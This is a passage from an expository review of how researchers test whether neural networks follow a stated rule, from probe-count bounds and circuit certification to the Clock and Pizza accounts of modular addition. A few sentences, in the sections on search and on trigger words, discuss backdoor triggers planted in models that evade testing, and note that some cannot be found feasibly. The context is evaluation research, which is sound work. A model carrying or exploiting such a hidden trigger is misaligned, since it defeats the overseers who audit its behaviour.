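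This kind of search works less well for text, because there is nothing halfway between two words. It also needs the network's outputs to show when it is getting closer to a mismatch. If a network reacts only to the complete word "zyrpluk", then "zyrplu" produces the same label as any other nonsense, and the search can't detect that it is close. Someone who plants a secret trigger in a model can exploit this. Finding a mismatch refutes the stated rule, but failing to find one is reassuring only to the extent that the search covered the possible inputs.

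### Slips and different rules

A wrong answer on an unusual input doesn't always mean that a network follows a different rule. People who can add still get some 30-digit sums wrong. Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, meaning their knowledge of a language, from their performance, which also depends on memory, attention and fatigue. Someone who claims that a network follows a certain rule can use the same distinction to dismiss any conflicting result as a performance error.

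The pattern of errors often shows whether this defence is plausible. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen gave some of the HANS examples to people recruited online, who were right 75% of the time when the answer was yes and 77% when it was no. Their mistakes were balanced, as one would expect of slips, whereas the models' mistakes were nearly all the ones the shortcuts predict. BERT also did well on other tasks that required it to tell subjects from objects, so an inability to tell them apart probably doesn't explain its failure on swapped sentences.

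Barman and colleagues' evaluation is harder to interpret. It grew out of Kripke's challenge and tests separately whether a model can state a general rule and whether it can apply one. In one experiment, a model reads a word problem about a woman who gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to write the general formula, (a − b − c) × d, and then apply that formula to a problem with the same structure about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks.

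Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B performed similarly when they solved the new problems directly (92% and 90% correct), but differed more when they had to use their own formulas (87% and 72%). Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems. It solved 181 of those 191 with the original quantities, but only 90 when the quantities were scaled up the most. On the behavioural view, the formula had become a poor description of the model's outputs, although it was still the correct solution to the problem. The simplest explanation is that these errors were slips in long calculations.

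In another experiment, the researchers gave models a rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. Suppose a model follows the rule but has the same small chance of a slip at each digit. If p is the probability of getting one digit right, then

accuracy on n digits = pⁿ

Qwen3-32B was right on 90% of five-digit sums. If it slipped at a constant rate per digit, it would be right on 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of 35-digit sums. It was right on 39%, and with only 100 sums at each length, the difference could be chance. Llama-3.1-70B was right on 82% of five-digit sums, so a constant rate would give about 25% on 35-digit sums. It got none of them right, which a constant rate of slips can't explain.

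Even Qwen3-32B's result isn't clear evidence of competence, because only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. For the other 66, it either used another method or recorded its steps incorrectly.

Barman and colleagues expect a system that has learned a rule to get gradually worse as the inputs become harder, and they take a sudden collapse as a sign that it hasn't learned one. They trained a small Llama model on sums with up to 15 digits. It was right 94% of the time within that range and 0.1% of the time on numbers one or two digits longer. But they acknowledge that longer numbers are also harder to read. They gave a small Qwen model, trained on up to 20 digits, markers that helped it line up the columns but contained nothing about how to carry. Its accuracy rose from 0% to 73% just beyond 20 digits, and from 0% to 34% at three or four extra digits.

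A reasonable way to test the slip defence is to give the network help that does not include the rule and see whether the errors go away. If they do, the network had probably learned more of the rule than its answers showed. Here the help removed some of the errors, so the small Qwen model had apparently learned part of a method for adding.

The Qwen and Llama models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026. The evaluation can show that a network does not follow a rule reliably, but, as Kripke's sceptic would insist, it can't prove that a network follows one.

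### Networks with no simple rule outside their training

A stated rule may also fail on unusual inputs because no simple rule describes what the network does there. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet and tested it on new cases. A network that already predicted orbits by calculating forces should have learned this easily.

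They call the method an inductive-bias probe, where inductive bias means a learner's tendency to fill gaps in its data in one way and not another. (The "probe" here is the whole procedure, including the extra training.) The network's force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and it should have found Newton's law:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

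Instead of Newton's law, the program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When the predictions came from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples came from one network with one set of weights, so its predictions all belonged to a single function. Five unrelated formulas more likely mean that none of them describes that function well.

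Sometimes an unexpected rule explains the failure better than the absence of a rule. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on the moves of the board game Othello, then gave them small new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the position on the board. They measured two things:

respecting the board = P(same answer, given the same board)
distinguishing boards = 1 − P(same answer, given different boards)

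The networks did poorly on both, although nearly all their moves had been legal. They gave more similar answers for two different boards when the same moves were legal on both. So they seemed to keep track of enough of the board to choose a legal move, but not always the rest. What they tracked was still useful, as one network learned to identify which colour had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the same type of network without Othello training.

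The researchers also ran a small test on three commercial language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt described the orbit but did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although the models' training text must have included Newton's law many times. Later models might do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model uses every rule it can state.

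A network always implements some rule in the strict sense, because its weights determine an output (or the probabilities of the possible outputs) for every input it can receive. But there may be no way to describe those outputs more briefly than by listing them. In that case, it is best to limit the claim to a range of inputs. "Adds numbers of up to 15 digits" is a useful and roughly accurate description of the small Llama model, while "adds" is not. An evaluator then needs to know whether the inputs that matter fall within that range.

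### Procedures that no input can separate

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure in the planetary experiment to how it was designed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so at the start of training the network had no information about which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

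The researchers then varied how many past positions the network received. When it received the last 100, a simple linear formula could recover the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse from the activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but the forces less accurately (about 0.9). When it received only the last two, a linear formula could recover the forces almost perfectly (0.999), but the ellipse less accurately (about 0.9). The network given 100 positions seemed to fit an ellipse to the path and continue it, like the astronomer Johannes Kepler, while the network given two seemed to calculate the force at each moment, like Newton.

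If both methods worked perfectly, they would predict the same next position for every planet in a closed orbit around a single sun, so no such orbit could show which one a network uses. An object moving fast enough to escape might, because its path is not an ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. The real networks did differ in accuracy, and the longer memory gave better long-range predictions, but only the activations suggested why. Even that evidence is incomplete, because a network can contain information it doesn't use, as the circuit M* did with D1.

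No search over inputs can separate two procedures that agree on every possible input, such as column addition and counting up. The extra training in Vafa and colleagues' method provides another kind of evidence. Two networks with identical outputs may change differently when trained on the same new examples, much as one of Davies's two speakers would revise one sentence and the other ten. Getting this evidence requires altering the network as well as choosing its inputs.

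## How many probes are enough

A network that reads ten on/off switches and answers True or False has 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs. If an examiner tries 1,000 of them and the stated rule predicts every answer, the network could still give either answer on each of the other 24, so 2^24 functions, or about 16.8 million, fit the results. Testing another input halves that number, but the examiner has to test every input to narrow it to one function.

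If all functions were equally likely, 1,000 correct predictions would be no evidence about the last 24 inputs. An examiner who wants to stop before testing every input must either accept a weaker conclusion, such as "the rule is right on at least 99% of inputs", or assume that the network follows one of a limited set of rules.

### Random probes

Suppose a network departs from a stated rule on a share ε of the inputs from some source, so that ε is their disagreement rate. If the examiner draws n inputs independently from that source, the chance that none of them reveals the difference is

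(1 − ε)^n ≤ exp(−εn)

To bring this chance down to δ, the examiner needs about

n = ln(1/δ) ÷ ε

If the disagreement rate is 1%, the examiner needs ln(20)/0.01, or about 300, random tests to keep the chance of missing it to 5%. More generally, if a rule has passed n random tests, the examiner can be 95% confident that it is wrong on less than about 3/n of the source's inputs.

This works for a rule that someone stated before the tests. If the examiner starts with a long list and adopts whichever rule passes, a wrong rule has more chances to get through by luck. Suppose the list contains k rivals, each of which disagrees with the network on at least a share ε of inputs. The chance that any of them survives is at most k(1 − ε)^n, so it is enough to use

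n = ln(k/δ) ÷ ε

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 990 probes for 1,000 rivals and about 1,680 for a million. The number of probes grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of k, the number of rivals.

The examiner only needs to count the rival rules, not list them. At most 2^100 rules can be written in 100 bits of a chosen language, and for that many the formula requires about 7,230 probes. An examiner could therefore search every rule of that length, pick one that passed 7,230 random tests, and be 95% confident that it was right on more than 99% of inputs. There are fewer short rules than long ones, so a bad short rule is less likely to be found that fits by luck. This reason for preferring short rules doesn't assume that the world is simple. However, the count is valid only if the examiner chooses the language before seeing the results.

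Without any such restriction, the formula is useless. The ten-switch network could implement any of 2^1,024 functions, for which the formula gives about 71,000 probes, far more than the 1,024 possible inputs.

Random probes can also miss rare disagreements. A network that departs from the rule on one input in 1,000 has a 74% chance of passing 300 tests. Whether this matters depends on how much the network is used. A system that answers a million questions a day would break the rule about 1,000 times daily. The calculation applies only to inputs from the same source as the probes.

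### A single trigger word

Suppose each input consists of five words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the network follows the stated rule unless the input contains one trigger word. About one input in 10,000 contains that word, so the examiner needs about 30,000 random probes for a 95% chance of including it. If the trigger is a pair of words that must both appear, the examiner needs about 370 million. If the trigger word is outside the vocabulary, as with "zyrpluk", the disagreement rate is zero and no number of random probes will find it.

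Once someone has specified the rival rule, one well-chosen probe is enough to test for it. An examiner who suspects a trigger word but doesn't know which one can still do better than random sampling by putting five untested words in every string. This covers the whole vocabulary in 10,000 strings, and is certain to find the trigger if the word is in the vocabulary and changes the network's output wherever it appears. Planted triggers may not meet these conditions. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some hidden triggers can't be found with any feasible number of queries.

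### Choosing the probes

Some sets of rival rules can be narrowed down with few probes. A network might, like Kripke's quus, add correctly while both numbers are below some threshold between 1 and 1,024 and otherwise answer 5. If an examiner asks it for 512 + 0, an answer of 512 means the threshold is above 512, and an answer of 5 means it is 512 or lower. Each probe can halve the remaining possibilities in this way, so ten are enough to find the threshold. In general, about ten probes will identify one rule among 1,000 if each probe splits the remaining rules evenly.

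Often no single probe can rule out every rival to the stated rule. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) describe a set of rules in which one labels every input True and each of the others labels a different single input False. Each probe can rule out only one of these others, so if the set has 1,000 rules, it takes 999 probes to confirm that the network labels every input True. This is the worst case for a set of that size, because k − 1 probes are always enough for k candidates, counting the stated rule. Each rival differs from the stated rule on at least one input, and the examiner can test one such input per rival.

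If the network does have an exception, somebody who knows where it is can prove it with just one probe. Similarly, it is hard to confirm that a network has no trigger word, even though demonstrating a known trigger is easy.

Goldman and Kearns were studying how a teacher who knows a rule can convey it through labelled examples. Their learner may settle on any rule in an agreed set that fits the examples, so the teacher has to rule out all the others. The teaching dimension of a set C is the number of examples that the hardest rule in it requires:

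TD(C) = max over rules c in C of (size of the smallest set of examples that only c fits)

An examiner testing a stated rule is in the same position as a teacher, because the examples that would teach the rule are also the probes that would eliminate its rivals. If the examiner must instead infer the rule from the network's answers, being sure of identifying it takes at least as many probes as the teaching dimension, and may take many more.

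The size of a set is a poor guide to its teaching dimension. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 2^1,000 rules of the form "contains all of these words", yet three strings are enough to confirm "contains 'dog' and 'tree'":

| String | Label | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| dog tree | True | The rule requires no other words |
| dog | False | The rule requires "tree" |
| tree | False | The rule requires "dog" |

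If rules can also forbid words, the examiner needs one more string, containing all 1,000 words. When the network labels it True, no word is forbidden.

Goldman and Kearns also identified a kind of set in which halving always works. The exclusive-or of two rules is a rule that gives True wherever they disagree. If the exclusive-or of any two rules in a set is also in the set, then any probe that eliminates a rival eliminates at least half of the rivals left. For the ten-switch network, the 1,024 rules of the form "an odd number of these switches are on" make up such a set. Ten probes, each with a different switch on and the rest off, are enough to identify which of these rules the network follows, compared with 1,024 probes when any function was possible.

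Rules with alternatives are harder to confirm. If the examiner knows that the rule tests for a single word, the string "lizard" and an empty string are enough to confirm "contains 'lizard'". Without that knowledge, these two strings don't rule out a second word that would also produce True. Goldman and Kearns's bound for such rules holds only if the learner knows how many alternatives there are. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, proved that rules built from "and" and "or" can have an exponential teaching dimension even when the formulas are fairly short. Confirming one of those rules may therefore take too many probes to run, even if somebody who knows the rule chooses every probe.

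Finding the smallest sufficient set of probes is computationally intractable in general, but repeatedly choosing the probe that would eliminate the most surviving rivals works fairly well. The resulting set is larger than the smallest one by at most a logarithmic factor.

### Machines with a limited number of states

So far, each input has been separate from the rest, but in many systems the response to an input also depends on earlier inputs. A finite-state machine is a simple model of such a system. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, and each input symbol makes it produce an output and either move to another state or stay in the same one. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, trace the problem of testing these machines to a 1956 paper by Edward Moore. The examiner has a complete description of one machine and wants to know whether an unknown machine behaves the same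 way.

Without further assumptions, no finite number of tests is enough to establish which rule a machine follows. However long the test, someone can build a machine that passes it and then does something else. But such a machine needs extra states to keep track of how far the test has gone. If the examiner knows the maximum number of states the machine can have, a finite set of tests can therefore determine what it will do on infinitely many inputs.

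For example, let the stated rule be that a machine reads 0s and 1s and reports after each symbol whether it has seen an odd number of 1s (output 1) or an even number (output 0). This rule needs two states, "odd" and "even". If the unknown machine has at most two states and the examiner can restart it, three strings are enough:

| Input | Output under the rule |
|---|---|
| 00 | 00 |
| 100 | 111 |
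| 110 | 100 |

If a two-state machine gives different outputs for a 0 at the start and a 0 after a 1, it must be in a different state each time, so those are its two states. The remaining outputs then determine where every transition leads. A machine with a third state could pass all three tests and still give the wrong output on 111, because it could behave differently after two 1s.

Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, gave a general method for constructing such tests. The tests take every transition and then add inputs that reveal which state it led to. Without those inputs, tests that take each transition only once will catch every wrong output, but they can miss a transition that gives the right output and leads to the wrong state.

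When the unknown machine may have more states than the rule, Chow's recipe also calls for following each transition with every string of extra inputs, up to one extra input per additional state. Allowing a third state in the example raises the number of test strings from three to six, and each further state doubles it. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words instead of two symbols, each additional state would multiply the number by about 1,000.

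If the machine has no additional states and the examiner can reliably restart it, Lee and Yannakakis give a total test length on the order of pn³ for n states and p input symbols. Some machines need a test that long. For 100 states and ten symbols, pn³ is ten million, which is a large but not absurd amount of testing.

Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner can efficiently identify an unknown machine, even without a stated rule, if it can ask for the output on any input and receives a counterexample whenever its guess is wrong. Someone examining a network usually has nobody to supply counterexamples and must look for them by testing, which again requires a limit on the number of states.

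Chow left the limit on the number of states to human judgement. Real software always has such a limit in principle, because a computer has finite memory, but Peleska (2008) points out that it is far too large for tests of this kind to be practical. The same is true of a large language model. The theory is more useful for a small network, or when evidence from inside a network suggests that only a few states matter for the task.

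### The price of a claim about a network's interior

In November 2026, He and colleagues extended this kind of calculation to claims about mechanism. Many of their examples concern attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers use interchange interventions, which swap in the heads' values from another prompt, to test whether a set of heads carries this answer. A swap succeeds if the model then prefers the other prompt's answer. A typical claim is that swaps of some set of heads succeed more than 90% of the time.

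Their aim is a certificate, meaning a stopping rule that asserts such a claim and is wrong with probability at most α, whatever the network is really like. How soon it can stop depends on how much evidence each trial provides. If an outcome x has probability P(x) under the real mechanism and Q(x) under another, the average evidence per trial in favour of the real one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

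KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x) ÷ Q(x)]

The information distance, D*, is this average for the hardest mechanism to distinguish among all those that would make the claim false. It assumes that the examiner divides the trials between the available experiments in the best way:

D* = max over divisions of the trials of (min over mechanisms that falsify the claim of average KL per trial)

He and colleagues prove that a certificate that is sure to assert a true claim needs, on average, at least

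ln(1/α) ÷ D*

trials. They also show that an adaptive method can approach this minimum as α becomes very small, even if the examiner knows nothing about the mechanism at the start.

If D* is zero, the examiner has at most an α chance of ever certifying the claim, however many trials they run. This happens when the examiner sees only the outputs of the two small noisy networks that He and colleagues built to have identical responses. Recording internal units doesn't always help. In some of the group's four-unit networks, recording only three units, one step after each intervention, gave exactly the same data for very different mechanisms. More trials of the same kind would not have distinguished the mechanisms, but recording the fourth unit as well could.

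For a claim that one set of heads succeeds more often than a threshold τ, D* has a simple form. If the true success rate is μ, then

D* = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln[(1 − μ)/(1 − τ)]

With a threshold of 0.90 and α = 0.05, this gives:

| True success rate | D* | Minimum average number of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0713 | about 42 |
| 0.95 | 0.0167 | about 180 |
| 0.92 | 0.00237 | about 1,260 |
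| 0.91 | 0.00057 | about 5,200 |
| 0.905 | 0.00014 | about 21,000 |

Near the threshold, halving the gap means the claim needs about four times as many probes. The earlier figure of 300 random probes comes from the same formula. If a stated rule is always right and the claim is that it is right more than 99% of the time, D* is ln(1/0.99) and the minimum is about 298 probes.

Researchers usually just try many sets of heads on a batch of prompts and report that one passed the threshold. He et al. tested how often this produces a false claim by setting the threshold half a percentage point above the best set's true rate, so that no set truly passed. The usual method produced a false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificates produced none in 3,600 attempts.

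An error rate of 38% is less surprising than it sounds, because a set with a true success rate of 89.5% will succeed on at least 91 out of 100 prompts more than a third of the time. Someone who wants only a rough success rate could ignore such errors, since half a point may not matter much. The errors matter more when the researcher also reports the size of the smallest set that passes, because a tiny change in the success rate can change that size from two heads to three.

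### Equal accuracy with different circuits

He and colleagues call the smallest set of components that passes the threshold a circuit, and they found that equally accurate networks can have circuits of different sizes. They trained 30 small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time, to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd. All 30 were perfectly accurate. At a threshold of 90%, the circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

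Ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, differed only in random seed, but the number of attention heads that had to be swapped varied among the final models. All ten were between 91% and 99% accurate on the task with Mary and John. Swapping one head was enough in two of them, four needed exactly two heads, and three needed exactly three. In the remaining model, no pair was enough, and the smallest sufficient set found had five heads. Swapping the best single head worked on 99.4% of prompts in one model and on only 23.6% in another.

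The circuit can also change during training without much effect on accuracy. In the most closely studied run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards. Meanwhile, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest sufficient set found grew from one head to five, changing size twelve times. The minimum work needed to certify the set's size varied 38-fold.

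This is good evidence that equal accuracy does not imply the same circuit, as He and colleagues define the term. It is weaker evidence that the models use different algorithms, since one model could use three heads for a step that another performs with one. Also, models that are 91% and 99% accurate don't behave identically.

Most claims need few probes, but a few that lie very close to the threshold need an enormous number. In the Pythia models, the most demanding 1% of true claims accounted for 54% of the total minimum number of probes. The share of claims that cannot be settled within a given probe budget falls no faster than the inverse square root of that budget, so quadrupling the budget at best halves the share.

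### Claims that some set suffices and that no smaller set does

The researchers then tried certificates on seven larger models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, for which they had no table of correct answers. They used the task with Mary and John, questions about capital cities, and multiple-choice questions. They searched for promising sets of heads, estimated the success rates in a pilot, and recorded each claim and the expected number of interventions before running the certificate on new prompts. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range 89% of the time.

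The researchers registered only claims that the pilot had already supported, and tested only those that it predicted would need a manageable number of interventions, so their success rate of 220 out of 223 does not mean that nearly all claims about circuits are true. It does show that they could predict how many interventions a test would need. The search and pilot used about eight million interventions on stored activations to find claims to certify, while certifying them took about 340,000 live interventions.

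All these claims had the form "some set of at most k heads suffices". To prove one, an examiner needs only a single set that works, so the minimum number of probes depends only on the best set. The models had up to 10^26 sets of the relevant sizes, but this hardly affected the number of probes needed, because only evidence gathered after the search proposes a set counts toward that set's certificate. The certificate includes a small penalty for each set proposed earlier, but none for sets the search never proposed.

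The claim that no smaller set suffices is false if even one smaller set works, so the examiner has to rule out every one. The minimum number of interventions is the sum of those needed to rule out each set. Testing each head in a model individually took roughly 1,000 interventions, while testing every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000 in models with 56,280 to 165,600 pairs.

Testing pairs of heads takes only about two interventions per pair. A set that succeeds at least 90% of the time has at most a 1% chance of failing twice in a row, so two failures are usually enough to dismiss a pair. Testing triples would take many more interventions, because a model with 336 heads has about 6.3 million triples. At two interventions each, the total would be more than 12 million.

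The researchers certified all 118 claims of this kind that they tested. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the two kinds of claim together fixed the circuit's size exactly. On the capital-cities task, the circuit had two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model but three in both the 0.5-billion and 3-billion versions, although all three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

An explanation that says a model "uses" a particular set of heads often suggests that the set is both sufficient and necessary. Evidence that the set is sufficient is usually much easier to obtain, and it leaves open whether a smaller set, or a completely different one, would also suffice.

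### Certifying one explanation

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), published a few months before He and colleagues' work, addresses a narrower task. Its method takes one explanation and a way to score it between 0 and 1 on each intervention, then bounds the explanation's average score over a stated range of inputs and interventions.

For a fixed number of tests, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality is enough. To estimate the average to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, it requires

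ln(2/0.05) ÷ (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 738 tests

Researchers often check results as they come in and stop when they like what they see. This gives a false claim many chances to look true, so an ordinary 95% interval will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often researchers check the results.

The more efficient version tests whether the average score could be 0.90 by imagining a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each new score. If the average is 0.90, the game is fair, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. So if the gambler reaches $20, the examiner can reject 0.90 with at most a 5% chance of error. The certificates of He and colleagues rest on the same principle.

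Betting needs fewer tests when the scores vary little, whereas Hoeffding's inequality ignores how much they vary. Asiaee tested a network that recognises handwritten digits against an explanation that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The explanation matched the network in 99% of tests. Certifying a match rate of at least 90% took 64 tests by betting and 1,141 by a Hoeffding-style sequence. For a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small, certifying that it recovered at least 90% of the model's normal behaviour took 102 tests by betting and 1,875 by the Hoeffding-style sequence. He and colleagues' formula implies that no method could average much below 42 tests in the first case, so betting leaves little room for improvement there.

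An examiner can concentrate on interventions that have already caused failures if they correct for it, for example by giving half the weight to interventions they sample twice as often. Sampling this way made certification slower in Asiaee's experiments. On one borderline claim, the median was 3,800 tests when sampling followed past failures and 1,217 when it was random. Asiaee found the adaptive method more useful for showing that an explanation was poor, but even there random sampling had the lower median, at 88 tests compared with 118. With only five runs of each, that difference could easily be chance.

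The choice of interventions affected the results more than the choice of statistics did. The 99% score came from tests that swapped each of the 256 units with a probability of 10%. When Asiaee raised this to 50%, the same explanation matched the network only 69% of the time. Both figures are correct, but a certificate for one swap probability does not apply to the other.

The method of He and colleagues can handle claims about huge numbers of possible circuits and estimate the work required in advance, while Asiaee's method is easier to add to an existing evaluation of a single explanation. Neither method can show that an explanation is the only one that fits. Asiaee describes certified fidelity as a solution to estimation, not identification. For instance, in the network with two copies of its input, the circuits "A only" and "B only" both reproduce the normal output perfectly. An examiner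 could use 29 tests to certify that "A only" is right at least 90% of the time, then use another 29 to certify the same of "B only".

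## Whether networks with the same behaviour really compute differently

He and colleagues found that equally accurate networks can need different numbers of attention heads, but this doesn't prove that the networks follow different algorithms. Better evidence comes from tasks so small that researchers can check every input and work out the network's steps in detail. The best studied of these tasks is modular addition, in which the total wraps around as on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12.

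### Adding on a circle

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping around at 59. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 such sums, and the networks compared in the paper reached perfect accuracy.

A network of this kind first converts each number into a list of numbers, its embedding. In many of the trained networks the embeddings formed circles, with the number t at the point

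(cos wt, sin wt), where w = 2πk/59

The whole number k sets the spacing around the circle, and a network usually has several circles with different values of k. Nanda and colleagues had already reported a network that used such circles to add angles, a procedure that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It relies on two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
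sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The network then gives each possible answer c a score, called a logit:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The Clock has to multiply a number that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this, but it is awkward for ordinary units because they only weight their inputs, add them up and set negative totals to zero.

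The second procedure, the Pizza, avoids the multiplication. It takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in the second pair of brackets has half the angle of the sum, so doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer. On an ordinary clock face, where each hour is 30°, it works like this:

| Sum | Angles of the two numbers | Angle of the midpoint | Distance from the centre | Doubled angle | Answer |
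|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 180° and 210° | 195° | 0.97 | 390°, the same as 30° | 1 |
| 10 + 3 | 300° and 90° | 15° | 0.26 | 30° | 1 |
| 10 + 4 | 300° and 120° | None | 0 | None | None |

The first two midpoints lie on one line through the centre, on opposite sides, so each answer owns a pair of opposite pizza slices. To double the angle, a network can use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, since two ordinary units are enough to produce an absolute value. The resulting score has an extra factor:

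Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza algorithm fails on 10 + 4 because those numbers are opposite each other on a circle of 12, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle of 59, but nearly opposite ones get weak scores. Using several circles solves the problem, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another.

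Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step by running every possible input through the layer that performs it, which showed what the layer does but not how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how by describing the layer as doing numerical integration. The layer's many units act like the thin strips added up to estimate the area under a curve.

### Telling Clock from Pizza

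Zhong and colleagues compared two networks in detail. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed at a constant value, so it could not use attention to multiply. They found that the first behaved like a Clock and the second like a Pizza.

One of their tests measured how the scores respond to tiny changes in the embeddings. In the Pizza, a and b matter only through the midpoint of their embeddings, so a small change to a's embedding has the same effect as the same change to b's. In the Clock, the effect of changing a's embedding depends on b. The researchers measured how closely the two effects matched, with 100% meaning that they always point the same way. The match was 99% for the constant-attention network and 33% for the ordinary one.

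Another test used only the score of the correct answer, which in the Pizza depends on the distance between a and b:

distance irrelevance = (average spread among sums with the same a − b) ÷ (spread among all sums)

A value near 0 means that the distance explains nearly all the variation. The value was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. After the researchers isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

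They then removed circles from the embeddings. With three circles left, the ordinary network was still perfect, while the constant-attention network fell to 91% accuracy. With one circle left, the constant-attention network got 33% of sums right and was always wrong at certain distances between a and b, as expected from the table above.

Whether these networks are extensionally equivalent depends on what counts as an output. They give the same answers, but someone who could also see the scores, or the probabilities derived from them, could calculate distance irrelevance without examining either network's internals. So this is a pure case of procedural underdetermination only for someone who sees just the final answers.

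When Zhong and colleagues gradually changed attention from constant to ordinary, the networks changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. In wider networks, this change happened at a higher level of attention. But only 34% of the successful one-layer networks had circular embeddings, and among networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The others had embeddings in lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. Most of the networks that solved the task were therefore neither clearly Clocks nor clearly Pizzas.

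### Whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that both are versions of a strategy based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, one can identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a group of numbers, and the answer is the one number in both groups.

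Since 59 is prime, it has no smaller factors to form exact groups like these, so the networks use approximate groups of numbers that are close together on one of the circles. Suppose a network has circles with k = 3, 17 and 44, as one of Zhong and colleagues' Pizzas did, and adds up a Clock score from each. The correct answer gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. An answer that is 20 too high is next to the correct one on the first circle, where it gets 0.99, but it gets only 0.08 and 0.86 on the others, for a total of 1.94. The paper proves that the number of circles needed for a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and finds the same pattern in trained networks of one to four layers, with and without attention.

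This unifies the networks by leaving out the step where Clock and Pizza differ. The paper compares the networks to two programs that search a graph in the same order, one using a linked list and the other a queue. Those programs would still be different by Pylyshyn's standard of strong equivalence, which also requires the same data structures.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and deny that the Clock occurs naturally. They start from the observation that, before cutting off negative values, each unit in the first layer after attention computes roughly

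cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts that differ from unit to unit. If φ equals ψ in every unit, they prove, the activations of all the units that share a value of k form a flat disc, which is exactly the Pizza's set of midpoints. If the shifts are independent, the activations form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, in four dimensions. A true Clock would produce a circle, which is impossible under either condition.

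They downloaded a Pizza and a Clock that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in such a group of units, and the activations formed a disc. Both also had their strongest activations where a and b were equal, a pattern supposed to be distinctive of the Pizza. The network that stood out formed a torus; it had no attention and received the two embeddings end to end instead of added together.

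This is strong evidence that the network labelled a Clock doesn't carry out the Clock's steps as Zhong and colleagues described them. It is weaker evidence that the two networks compute in the same way, because their scores respond very differently to the inputs even though they share a disc in one layer. The best-known example of two algorithms with the same behaviour may be one algorithm with different weightings, and researchers needed two years and access to every weight to see this possibility.

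### Three accounts of multiplying permutations

A similar dispute arose over networks that learn to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a row of items. Five items have 120 permutations. Applying two permutations in sequence has the same effect as a single permutation, called their product, which the network has to output.

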